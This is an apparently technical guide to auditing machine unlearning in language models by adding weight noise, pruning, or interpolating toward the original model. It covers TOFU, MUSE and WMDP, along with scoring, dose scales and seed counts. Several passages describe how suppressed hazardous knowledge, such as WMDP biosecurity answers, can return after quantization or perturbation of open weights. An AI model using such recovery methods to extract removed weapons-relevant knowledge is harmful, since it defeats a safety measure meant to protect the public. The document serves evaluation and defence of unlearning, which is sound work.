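# Testing machine unlearning with weight noise, pruning and interpolation toward the original model

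## Unlearning as a change of weights, and three ways to disturb it

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for making a trained model behave as if it had never seen some of its training data. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and developers can't just find a fact there and delete it. Training a new model on everything except the unwanted data would reliably remove it, but this is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods instead train the finished model a little further to make the unwanted answers unlikely. Developers may want this because of privacy law or copyright claims, and some also hope to remove technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

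*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning with invented authors, such as Carmen Montenegro, a writer of historical fiction. Suppose a developer has trained a model on facts about Montenegro and many other invented authors, and now wants it to forget her. The questions and answers about her form the forget set. Those about the other authors form the retain set, which the model should still answer as before. The model before unlearning is the original model, with weights θ_o, and the model afterwards is the unlearned model, with weights θ_u. A third model, the retrained model, is trained only on the retain set and represents perfect forgetting. It has seen no facts about Montenegro, though it may still guess her genre correctly now and then.

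The unlearning update is the difference between the two sets of weights:

Δ = θ_u − θ_o

Δ contains every change that unlearning made to the model, and it is usually small. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that unlearning runs on the common benchmarks use a peak learning rate of 0.00001 or less. The learning rate governs the size of each training step. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained at a peak of 0.0003, at least thirty times as high. Most unlearning methods also penalise any loss of utility, meaning performance on everything the model was not supposed to forget, and this penalty keeps the weights even closer to their original values.

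Such a small change could have either removed the information from the weights or suppressed it, leaving it in the weights but keeping the model from expressing it. A user who asks about Montenegro's genre cannot tell which happened, because the model fails to answer in both cases. Disturbing the weights can sometimes distinguish the two. Random noise carries no facts about Montenegro, so if the model with added noise names her genre more reliably than the retrained model could guess it, the information must have been in θ_u. If the model still fails to answer, that is weaker evidence of removal, because a different disturbance might recover the information.

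### The methods under test

Gradient difference (GradDiff) is the simplest of the methods that recur in this literature. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the right answer. GradDiff minimises −L_forget + L_retain, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The first term has no lower bound, so training for too long can wreck the model. Maini and colleagues saw some of their unlearned models produce gibberish after two passes through the forget set.

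Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a repair for that collapse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) adapts it from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers; NPO keeps only the worse one, the answer to be forgotten. For a question x with answer y, the loss is

−(2/β) · log sigmoid( −β · log[ p_θ(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ] )

where p_θ is the probability under the model in training, p_ref the probability under the original model, and β a constant. Once the first has fallen far below the second, the loss flattens out near zero and the pressure on the weights fades.

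SimNPO drops the original model from this formula. It replaces the ratio with the answer's average log-probability per token and adds a margin. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), which introduced SimNPO, argues that the comparison with the original model biases NPO and limits how well it makes a model forget.

"I don't know" training teaches the model a reply to give in place of the forgotten answer. Maini and colleagues wrote 100 variants of "I do not know the answer" and trained on them directly, after finding that the standard preference objective, direct preference optimization (DPO), was unstable. A version called IdkDPO does use DPO. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes it as pairing each forget-set answer with an "I don't know" answer and shifting the model's preference from the first to the second, with a fixed reference model for comparison.

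Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained the model so that, at one chosen layer, its activations on forget-set text move towards a fixed random direction while its activations on ordinary text stay close to the original model's. They updated only that layer and the two before it, so Δ is zero everywhere else. Linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the answer off the activations, did only slightly better than chance, which they took as evidence that the knowledge was not merely hidden. But because so few layers had changed, they also wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

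### The benchmarks

Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which has 20 questions on each of 200 invented authors, or 4,000 in all. Its three standard forget sets cover 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. The largest, forget10, holds 400 questions. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, a newcomer's project write-up on the forum LessWrong, instead gives 450 authors and 900 forget-set questions. *Does routine compression undo LLM unlearning*, a similar write-up, gives the correct number of authors but only 200 questions in forget10. Because the authors are fictitious, a model can know about them only from the fine-tuning that precedes the test. The retrained model therefore takes little compute to produce, since it requires fine-tuning the same base model on the retain set alone.

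*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text for its two forget sets, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The news set has 0.8 million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), while the paper gives both 1.1 and 3.3 million for the novels. It scores models on six criteria. For the data owner, it checks whether the model recites the text, answers questions about it or shows signs of having been trained on it. For the deployer, it checks whether the model remains useful and whether unlearning still works with large forget sets and with successive requests.

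WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. RMU lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biosecurity part, and by one point on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The facts tested by WMDP come from the model's original training on web-scale text, rather than from fine-tuning done to plant them, so producing a true retrained model would require repeating that training with the relevant documents filtered out.

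### From rounding to perturbation

Work on compression raised the suspicion that a crude disturbance might bring answers back. Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few permitted values, sixteen of them at 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues rounded models unlearned on MUSE and found that, for methods with a utility penalty, the share of the targeted knowledge still present rose from an average of 21% at full precision to 83% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. They attribute the 4-bit result to the small size of Δ, because when the gap between permitted values is wider than the update, θ_u and θ_o mostly round to the same number. The problem persists but is no longer severe for every method. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) finds that unlearning is generally weaker after 4-bit rounding than after 8-bit rounding, while *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*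 (2026) reports a method that keeps most of its forgetting at 4 bits.

A tester can gradually vary the strength of noise, pruning and interpolation, whereas rounding comes in only a few sizes. The dose is the strength the tester chooses. All three methods change the weights without training on any data, unlike relearning, where further training brings the forgotten answers back.

The first perturbation adds Gaussian noise:

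θ_u + σε

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one per weight, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The dose is the noise level σ. The direction of the noise is unrelated to Δ, and each new draw of ε gives a different model.

Pruning sets some weights to zero:

M ⊙ θ_u

M is a mask of ones and zeros with the same shape as the weights, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Magnitude pruning sets the mask to zero for the weights closest to zero. The dose is the sparsity, the share of weights removed. Zeroing a weight removes both its original value and its share of the update, and little original value is lost when the weight is tiny.

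Interpolation moves the model partway back along the path that unlearning took:

θ_u − αΔ = (1 − α)θ_u + αθ_o

Interpolation gives the unlearned model at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. It is the only one of the three disturbances that specifically targets the weight change made by unlearning.

The three methods affect a single weight differently. Suppose unlearning raised a weight from 0.020 in the original model to 0.023, so its entry in Δ is 0.003. Noise with σ = 0.01 and a draw of −0.4 lowers it to 0.019, past its original value, but another draw could just as easily have moved it further away. Pruning either leaves it at 0.023 or sets it to 0, depending on how it ranks among the other weights. Interpolation with α = 0.5 moves it to 0.0215, halfway back to its original value.

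### Who can do this, and why they would

Noise and pruning require only the unlearned weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can apply them in a few lines of code, without having the forget set or knowing which unlearning method the developer used. Customers who can use the model only through a chat window or an API cannot apply them.

Interpolation also needs θ_o, so it has little use as an attack, because anyone with the original weights can query the original model directly. It is more useful as a diagnostic. Recovery is guaranteed at α = 1, so the tester looks for the smallest α that restores the forgotten information. Recovery through interpolation is weaker evidence than recovery through noise that the unlearned weights still held the information, because θ_o itself contains it.

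Which results matter depends on who is disturbing the weights and why. An attacker wants the forgotten answers and will accept a damaged model to get them. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* calls quantization one of the easiest attacks on unlearning because it requires no access to the training pipeline, no special prompts and no optimization. The same is true of noise and pruning. Published tests hide a difficulty for the attacker, because the tester has an answer key. An attacker who tries twenty noise draws and gets five different genres for Montenegro does not know which to believe.

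A deployer may undo the forgetting by accident. In the usual scenario, a developer tests the unlearned model at full precision and finds the forgetting satisfactory, then the developer or a customer compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware. Only amounts of compression that leave the model usable matter here, because nobody would deploy a broken one. Zhang and colleagues presented their finding as a problem for ordinary deployment. *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the corresponding problem for pruning, which is also a normal way to shrink a model, whereas Gaussian noise has no such routine use.

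The risk of the accident depends heavily on the model and the unlearning method. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* measured answer probability, the average probability a model gives to the tokens of the correct answer when that answer is fed to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit rounding raised it from 0.028 to 0.672 after GradDiff and from 0.067 to 0.649 after RMU, but only from 0.088 to 0.210 after SimNPO. The retrained model's value was 0.104. These figures call for some caution because the post gives the wrong size for TOFU and carries an automated rejection notice under LessWrong's rule against text written with language models. *Does routine compression undo LLM unlearning* found much less recovery in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, where 4-bit rounding closed 22% of the gap between the unlearned and original models for NPO and hardly any of it for SimNPO or IdkDPO. Even the NPO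 model did not write out the forgotten facts when asked 20 forget-set questions. Both are small projects by beginners, and the second, by its own account, repeated no runs.

An auditor has the most access, with the unlearned weights, the answer key, often the original weights and sometimes a retrained model. The auditor can therefore apply all three perturbations at any strength. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared software framework for running unlearning methods and benchmarks, describes stress tests as usually critical for model owners who must verify compliance. Its stress tests are relearning, quantization and probing, so an auditor who wants noise, pruning or interpolation has to add them. The paper also separates benign interventions, which do not reintroduce the forgotten knowledge, from those that do, such as training on the forget set again. Noise and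 pruning are benign by this definition but interpolation is not, which is a reason to report its results separately.

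## Setting up the test: reference models, scoring and dose

Before disturbing any weights, an auditor should choose the models to compare against, the score, the doses, the amount of damage to tolerate, and the number of repetitions. A sweep over many doses and several scores will often produce one combination that looks like recovery, and an auditor who picks the score afterwards may report that one.

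### Reference models and the recovery fraction

Suppose noise raises the answer probability on the questions about Carmen Montenegro to 0.50. To interpret that number, the auditor needs to know where the unlearned model started and how well the original model did. The recovery fraction combines the three scores:

recovery fraction = (perturbed − unlearned) / (original − unlearned)

If the unlearned model scores 0.05, the original 0.95, and the unlearned model with noise 0.50, the noise has closed 0.45 of the 0.90 gap, so the recovery fraction is 50%. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies the same formula to relearning.

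The retrained model allows a stricter version. Assume it scores 0.10, because some answers are easy to guess. Unlearning has then overshot, making the right answers less likely than they are for a model that never saw them. Climbing from 0.05 back to 0.10 takes no knowledge of Montenegro, so the stricter version ignores that part:

strict recovery fraction = (perturbed − retrained) / (original − retrained)

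With the assumed scores this is 0.40/0.85, or 47%. The choice of version matters more when recovery is small. A perturbed score of 0.10 counts as 6% recovery on the ordinary version and as none on the strict one. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which evaluates unlearning in models that handle images and text, likewise marks recovery after relearning only where it exceeds the retrained reference.

The ordinary recovery fraction becomes unstable if the model has barely forgotten anything. *Project Write Up*, a small project on TOFU, nearly used an RMU model whose answer probability on the forget set was still 0.834. If the original scored 0.88, a rise of 0.02 would count as more than 40% recovery. The auditor should first check that the model has forgotten. Dorna and colleagues exclude any model that does not pass as unlearned on the score in question from their stress tests.

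The original and retrained models need the same perturbation as the unlearned one. Noise damages every model, and if it lowers the original's score from 0.95 to 0.70, even an unlearned model with all its knowledge intact would probably not get back to 0.95. The 50% above would then understate the recovery. Perturbing the retrained model guards against overstating it. That model has no facts about Montenegro to recover, so if noise raises its score, the rise must come from something else, such as a change in how it words its answers. If its score rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the fraction with all three models perturbed becomes (0.50 − 0.12)/(0.70 − 0.12), or 66%.

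For noise, the auditor should add the same random draws to all three models. For interpolation, a comparable control moves the retrained model the same fraction of the way toward the original model, θ_o. This shows how far a model never trained on the answers must move before it produces them.

Work on relearning has used similar controls. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. They divided the models' accuracy by that of the original model after the same training, and the ratio was at least 88% for facts learned in pretraining. This ratio does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 75% on four-option questions, a model that guessed at random would score 25% and still have a ratio of one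 third.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed why a model without the knowledge is a necessary control. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. It then did significantly better on questions about other authors, whom it had never encountered. Noise and pruning involve no training, so they cannot teach a model patterns that carry over between questions, but they might raise the score in some other way. Only applying them to the retrained model can show whether they do.

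For WMDP there is usually no retrained model. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, tested how much this matters for their own score, which is computed by copying activations from the unlearned model into the original to see whether the original can still recover the fact from them. Leaving out the retrained model barely changed the ranking of 150 unlearned models (rank correlation 0.994), but a single model's score no longer had a fixed scale. Similarly, a perturbation test without a retrained model can probably compare two methods but not establish how far either is from perfect forgetting.

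### Choosing a score

Answer probability can reveal a partial return of knowledge before the model writes any of it out. For instance, the small NPO model described earlier gave the right answers more probability after 4-bit rounding but still did not generate them. Measuring answer probability also takes little compute, since the auditor feeds in the correct answer and reads off the probabilities in one pass.

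The usual score on TOFU, the geometric average of the answer's token probabilities, can rise even when the model is no closer to recalling the unlearned fact, because most words in an answer don't state that fact. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, of which eight are predictable phrasing and two name the genre. If a perturbation raises the probability of each predictable token from 0.3 to 0.8 and leaves each genre token at 0.01, the average rises from 0.15 to 0.33. Lee, Kim and Jo avoid this by scoring only the tokens that name the fact.

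Free generation is closer to what a user or an attacker would see. The usual automatic score is ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording overlaps with the reference answer. It too rewards matching phrases unrelated to the fact, and it falls when damage makes the model write badly. Lee, Kim and Jo point out that rounding can also lower ROUGE regardless of what the model has retained. A fall in ROUGE during a perturbation test is therefore no evidence that the forgetting was deep. Lee, Kim and Jo also point out that the formula Dorna and colleagues use for stability penalises only increases, and they replaced it with one that penalises changes in either direction.

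Dorna and colleagues compared twelve scores on 30 models trained with the forget-set facts and 30 trained without them. For each score, they measured how often a model trained with the facts scores higher than one trained without them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Answer probability reached 0.82 and ROUGE 0.79. Extraction strength reached 0.92 and was the most reliable score overall. To compute it, the tester gives the model longer and longer beginnings of the correct answer until it completes the rest exactly. The score is higher when a shorter beginning is enough.

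They also rated answer probability lower because it tends to rise after 4-bit rounding. That is a fault in a score meant to certify a model without changes, but a perturbation test needs a score that responds when suppressed knowledge starts to come back. A reasonable choice is to measure answer probability on the tokens that state the fact, and to have the model write out answers to a sample of questions at each dose.

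Multiple-choice accuracy is the standard score on WMDP, and it depends heavily on how the tester reads the answer. The tester can let the model write a response and look for a letter in it, or take the most probable of the four letters, whatever the model would have written. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), the same RMU model scored 14% on the biosecurity questions by its written answers and 30% by its letter probabilities. Only 37% of its written responses were in the right format, and 39% of those were correct.

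Forced choice also hides refusals. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the biosecurity questions. The original model chose it 12% of the time, the RMU model 63% and the NPO model 94%. With only four options, a tester would have recorded a guess each time. The scoring method also affected the results when Feng and colleagues tested an attack that puts an optimised string of text before each question. The attack nearly restored the original accuracy when they compared letter probabilities, but did little when they scored generated text.

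A 2026 study of WMDP checkpoints also examined the models' written reasoning. The author tested several interventions on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including removing one direction from their activations. This removal raised forced-choice accuracy on biosecurity from 28% to 54% for the RMU model and from 34% to 58% for a variant of RMU. The author then had the models write out their answers to a sample of the questions that had changed from wrong to correct. The reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for the variant. In the rest, the text contradicted the chosen option, was incoherent, or gave no support for it.

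As a baseline for these percentages, the reasoning supported the answer in 63% and 60% of cases on questions that the two models had answered correctly all along. Much of the incoherence was therefore present before the intervention. The samples were small, and the intervention edited activations rather than weights. Still, the result suggests that a rise in multiple-choice accuracy may overstate how much usable knowledge the model has recovered.

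### The chance-level trap

Enough damage will bring any model to about 25% on WMDP, the level of random guessing. Accuracy falls if the model started above 25% and rises if it started below, and the rise looks like recovery.

Suppose the original model scores 65% and the unlearned model scores 14%. If a perturbation damages the unlearned model so badly that it picks answer letters at random, accuracy rises to 25%. The recovery fraction is then 11/51, or 22%, even though the perturbation has recovered no knowledge.

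A score of 14% is too low to be explained by random guessing. On about 1,300 questions, roughly the size of the biosecurity part of WMDP, a model that guesses at random scores between 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of runs. A model that scores well below that range is either failing to answer in the right format or steering away from the correct option, which requires some information about which option is correct. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives 25% as the chance level but treats lower accuracy as more successful forgetting, which makes sense only down to 25%.

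When the unlearned model scores below chance, recovery should be measured from the chance level instead. Even that level, 25%, may be too low a starting point. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) estimated what a perfectly unlearned Gemma 2 9B would score on the cybersecurity questions. Human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled questions tested harmless knowledge. If the model kept its original 58% accuracy on those 20 and guessed on the other 108, it would score about 30%, or 37% if it got all 20 right.

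Some questions can also be answered by guessing from the answer options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) showed three large models only the options from the biosecurity part and removed the items that could be guessed this way. The remaining 868 questions are a better basis for a perturbation test than the full set.

Answer probability has a much lower chance level. A model guessing evenly over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would give each one a probability close to zero, so complete collapse cannot be mistaken for recovery. Milder damage can still raise an overshooting model's answer probability back to the retrained level, so the strict fraction is useful here too.

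### Putting the doses on one scale

Noise level, sparsity and α are in different units. One way to compare them is by the Euclidean length of the weight change each produces, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. If N weights each change by a typical amount s, the length is s√N.

If a model has 8 billion weights, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, its weight vector has a length of about 1,790, which is 0.02 times the square root of 8 billion (about 89,400). If unlearning changes each weight by 0.000025, in line with what *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* measured for GradDiff in an 8-billion-weight model, the update Δ has a length of about 2.2. The measured figure is an average size, so the true length is at least this, and it is greater if a few weights account for most of the change. Noise at σ =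 0.001 has a length of about 89.

Pruning takes one more step, because each weight it removes changes by its own size. In a normal distribution, the 20% of weights closest to zero lie within t = 0.253 standard deviations, which here means between −0.0051 and 0.0051. Their share of the total squared length is

0.20 − 2t·φ(t) ≈ 0.0042

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The square root of 0.0042 is 0.065, so pruning a fifth of the weights moves the model by 6.5% of its length, or about 117.

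| Change to the weights | Length | Share of weight length |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, α = 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.06% |
| Whole unlearning update (α = 1) | 2.2 | 0.13% |
| Noise, σ = 0.0001 | 8.9 | 0.5% |
| Pruning, 10% | 41 | 2.3% |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 89 | 5% |
| Pruning, 20% | 117 | 6.5% |
| Pruning, 50% | 478 | 27% |

Recovery depends on a perturbation's direction as well as its length. Interpolation restores everything with a move of 2.2, while noise forty times as long might restore nothing. To cancel the update, a perturbation has to move the model by 2.2 in the direction of −Δ. The noise's component along any fixed direction is random, with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.001, the noise therefore typically moves the model only about 0.001 along the update, forward or backward, and nearly all of its length of 89 lies in other directions. This hardly reverses the update, so if noise brings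 answers back, it must do so by disrupting whatever suppresses them. Pruning, by contrast, moves the model in a direction that depends on the weights themselves.

The conversion is still useful for choosing doses and for comparing models of different sizes. Real layers differ in scale, so σ = 0.001 is 5% of the typical weight in a layer with standard deviation 0.02 but 20% in a layer with standard deviation 0.005. An auditor can set σ to a fixed share of each layer's standard deviation or use one σ throughout, but has to report which. The auditor should also report which layers they perturbed, particularly for RMU, which updates only three layers.

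It makes sense to space noise doses by a constant factor, say σ = 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003, and to continue until the model breaks. Sparsity needs finer steps because recovery on TOFU has appeared within a narrow range. For α, steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1 are enough to start.

Rounding can distort the smallest doses. Dorna and colleagues load their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Noise much smaller than that leaves most such weights unchanged after rounding, and a weight halfway between two neighbouring values is rounded to one of them. The auditor should therefore perturb and evaluate the model in 32-bit precision, and run a dose of zero through the same code to check that it reproduces the unlearned model's score.

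### The utility floor

The utility floor is the lowest level of general performance at which a perturbed model still counts as usable. Dorna and colleagues exclude unlearned models that have lost more than 20% of their utility, and Lee, Kim and Jo require at least 80% of the original model's utility. Deeb and Roger allow a drop of at most 5% in retain-set accuracy in their main results and report looser limits separately. All three apply the limit to the unlearned model before the stress test, but a perturbation test must also apply it to the perturbed model afterward.

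A model can look robust because it was already broken before the test. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) tried relearning on versions of Llama-3.1-8B unlearned on WMDP. The RMU model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten topics. Models unlearned with GradDiff and two other destructive methods regained at most about one point. Ataee and Triantafillou attribute this to general collapse, since those models had also lost their other abilities.

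A broken model can also improve overall. In the 2026 study of WMDP checkpoints, training the GradDiff model on unrelated maths problems raised its biosecurity accuracy from 26% to 54%, but also raised its score on the general test MMLU from 25% to 55%. The training seems to have repaired the whole model, so the biosecurity gain is weak evidence about the forgotten topic in particular. Perturbation without training can have a similar effect, as pruning did with one GradDiff model on TOFU. The auditor should therefore plot utility at every dose and treat a rise with as much suspicion as a fall.

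The standard utility score on TOFU is the harmonic mean of nine measurements. Answer probability, ROUGE and a preference for true over false answers are each measured on the retain set, real authors and general facts. A single low measurement lowers a harmonic mean sharply. If eight measurements are 0.8 and one is 0.05, the score is 0.30, so it helps to look at all nine before concluding that the whole model has collapsed.

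General tests can also miss damage close to the forgotten topic. In Ataee and Triantafillou's experiment, RMU reduced the model's accuracy on neighbouring subjects such as virology and college biology by 28%, while its predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text were no worse. If a perturbation restores accuracy on virology as well as on the forgotten questions, some of the apparent recovery may come from repairing the model's general knowledge of biology. For Montenegro, the neighbouring questions are those about the other invented authors.

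When an audit tests for accidental recovery in deployment, a sensible default for the utility floor is 80% of the original model's utility. The floor can be much lower when the concern is an attacker. The simplest way to serve both purposes is to show the whole dose-response curve and mark the floor on it.

### How many seeds

The auditor should make several noise draws at each dose and report their mean and spread. Keeping only the best draw instead shows what a lucky attacker could get. Pruning and interpolation involve no randomness, so repeating them on the same model gives the same result.

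There is more randomness further back. Training the original model depends on a random seed, and so does unlearning it. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, separated the two by training 75 image classifiers and unlearning each with ten seeds. When the task was to forget a whole class of images, results for most methods varied more between trained models than between unlearning runs. Extra unlearning runs from a single trained model cannot average that variation away. With noise draws added as a third level, their formula for the variance of the average result becomes

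(1/I) · [ V_train + (1/J) · ( V_unlearn + V_noise/K ) ]

for I trained models, J unlearning runs on each and K noise draws on each unlearned model, where each V is the variance that one source contributes.

Suppose the recovery fraction varies with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between trained models, 4 between unlearning runs and 8 between noise draws. Twenty draws on a single unlearned model leave an uncertainty of 7.4 points. Spreading the twenty draws over five separately trained and unlearned models, four on each, reduces the uncertainty to 3.7 points. This is practical on TOFU, where Lanyon and colleagues trained a new original model from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in about ten minutes.

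Longer unlearning runs may need more seeds. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) used four seeds and found that the runs agreed closely for the first few steps, then drifted further and further apart. A few seeds can be enough when the difference between two methods is consistent. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* used three, and adding its method to SimNPO reduced recovery with every seed.

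Someone auditing a single released model can add noise draws but cannot vary the training or the unlearning. Twenty draws may show precisely how that model responds to noise, but another model unlearned by the same method could respond quite differently.

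## Adding random noise to the weights

Random noise is easy to add and hard to interpret. The procedure has five steps:

1. Load the unlearned model in 32-bit precision, keep a clean copy of θ_u, and measure answer probability on the forget set and utility without noise.
2. Pick a seed and draw ε, one standard normal number for every weight.
3. For each noise level σ, multiply ε by σ, add the result to the clean copy, and measure both scores again.
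4. Go back to step 2 with a new seed until there are enough draws.
5. Run the same seeds and noise levels on the original and retrained models.

Because step 3 reuses ε at every noise level, each seed gives a curve along one direction instead of a set of unrelated points. The tester should start from the clean copy each time because noise accumulates. Adding two independent draws at σ = 0.001 is equivalent to adding one at about 0.0014. The tester can regenerate ε from the seed one layer at a time instead of storing it, which would take as much memory as the model. With four noise levels, twenty seeds and three models, the test takes 240 evaluations.

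### One noise level for every layer, or one for each

A σ that barely affects one network can badly damage another. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports, for each of five image classifiers, the smallest tested σ at which adding Gaussian noise to all the weights lowered accuracy by at least ten percentage points. This σ was 0.001 for ResNet-50 and 0.02 for EfficientNet-B0.

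Accuracy also fell abruptly. RepVGG-A2's accuracy was 77% without noise, less than ten points lower at σ = 0.001, and 0.08% at σ = 0.002. Each of the other four models had lost less than ten points at one tested noise level and at least 40 by the next. The experiment used one seed and no language models, so its thresholds can't be applied to language models. But a tester who sees a similar drop should add more noise levels just below it, where a suppressed answer might return while the model still works.

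The earlier remedy for differences in scale between layers was to set each layer's noise to a fixed fraction c of the standard deviation of its weights. Another is multiplicative noise, which replaces each weight w with w(1 + cε). *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) uses multiplicative noise to damage language models and compare their errors with those of people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Its reasons for using Gaussian noise include that the noise is graded, which allows smooth dose-response curves, and can be confined to chosen layers. The paper acknowledges that other kinds of damage could produce different patterns.

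If the weights in each layer centre on zero, scaling the noise by layer and using multiplicative noise move the model by about the same total length, but they distribute the noise differently. Suppose c = 5% and a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. Scaling by layer adds noise of about 0.001 to every weight. Multiplicative noise adds about 0.001 to a weight of 0.02, but only 0.000005 to a weight of 0.0001. If unlearning shifted both weights by 0.000025, the multiplicative noise would be forty times as large as the update to the larger weight, but only a fifth as large as the update to the smaller one. Because multiplicative noise hardly disturbs the changes unlearning made to the smallest weights, scaling by layer is the better default for an unlearning audit.

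For RMU, which changes only three layers, the tester can also add noise to those three alone and then, as a control, to three others. If the model outputs Carmen Montenegro's genre again only when the noise is in the changed layers, the noise is probably disrupting a suppression mechanism there.

### Why noise almost never reverses the update

As the comparison of doses showed, noise barely moves the model along the unlearning update. To see why, let u be the update divided by its own length, u = Δ/‖Δ‖, so that u has length 1. The component of the noise along u is

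σ(ε·u) = σ(ε₁u₁ + ε₂u₂ + … + ε_d u_d)

where d is the number of weights. A sum of independent normal variables is also normal, and the variance of this one is σ²(u₁² + … + u_d²) = σ². The typical component along the update is therefore σ, however many weights the model has. The noise as a whole has a length of about σ√d. The ratio between the two is 1/√d, about 0.00001 for 8 billion weights, so the noise is almost exactly at right angles to the update.

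In the earlier example, the update had a length of 2.2. To undo 1% of it at σ = 0.001, the noise would need a component of −0.022 along the update, which is 22 standard deviations from the mean. The probability of that is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁷, so trying more seeds would not help. A larger σ would not help either, because the typical component would match the whole update only at σ = 2.2. That is more than a hundred times the size of a typical weight, and much smaller noise would already destroy the model. Whether noise brings answers back therefore depends on how the model responds to changes in all the other directions.

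### The average effect depends on curvature

For small σ, the forget loss L near the unlearned model is approximately

L(θ_u + σε) ≈ L(θ_u) + σ g·ε + (σ²/2) εᵀHε

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change. Averaged over many draws, the slope term is zero, because ε is as likely to point uphill as downhill. In the curvature term, the average of ε_i·ε_j is 1 when i and j are the same weight and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal of H remains:

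average change in L = (σ²/2) · tr(H)

The trace tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, or the total curvature. A forgotten answer has a high loss, and recovering the answer lowers that loss. Noise therefore lowers the forget loss on average only if the total curvature is negative, which means the loss surface around the unlearned model is more like a hilltop than a valley.

Ordinary training tends to leave a model in a valley for the data it has learned. After unlearning, a hilltop is at least possible on the forget set. For a single token, the Hessian is the sum of two parts. One describes how the output probabilities respond to changes in the model's raw scores for each token (its logits), and its trace is never negative. The other is

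Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇²z_k

where z_k is the logit of token k, p_k is the token's probability, ∇²z_k is the matrix of second derivatives of z_k, and y_k is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. This part can have either sign. It vanishes when the model is certain of the correct token, and it can be large when the model gives that token almost no probability, which is the state unlearning aims for. Negative curvature is thus more plausible on forgotten answers than on well-remembered ones, though nothing guarantees it.

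*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) includes plots of the forget loss around an original model and an NPO-unlearned one. Each plot covers a two-dimensional slice of weight space, while the Hessian trace sums the curvature over every direction, so the model can appear to be at a local maximum of the forget loss by one measure but not the other.

A tester can separate slope from curvature by evaluating each draw twice, once with ε and once with −ε. If σ is small enough for the approximation to hold, the average of the two changes in loss contains only the curvature term, and half their difference contains only the slope term. The tester can check the approximation by testing whether the paired average scales with the square of σ. For example, a change of −0.01 at σ = 0.0001 should become about −0.09 at σ = 0.0003. If the average doesn't scale this way, the trace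 no longer predicts the effect of the noise.

The average answer probability follows a different rule from the average loss. If L is the average loss per token of one answer, then p = e^(−L) is the usual TOFU score for that answer, and the same expansion gives

average change in p = (σ²/2) · p · (‖g‖² − tr(H))

The score can therefore rise on average even where the curvature is positive, provided the curvature is smaller than the squared length of the gradient. Suppose an answer starts at a probability of 0.01, and half the noise draws raise it to 0.1 while the other half lower it to 0.0001. The average probability rises fivefold, to 0.05, but the average loss also rises, from 4.6 to 5.8, which looks like deeper forgetting. An auditor should report both averages, because the result of the audit could depend on which one is used.

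### The best of many draws

The slope averages out over many draws, but it can strongly affect a single one. The slope term σg·ε is normally distributed with standard deviation σ‖g‖. The chance that a standard normal number falls below −t is roughly e^(−t²/2), so the lowest of N draws should lie near the value of t for which N·e^(−t²/2) = 1. Solving for t gives √(2 ln N). The best of N seeds therefore lowers the forget loss by roughly

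σ‖g‖√(2 ln N)

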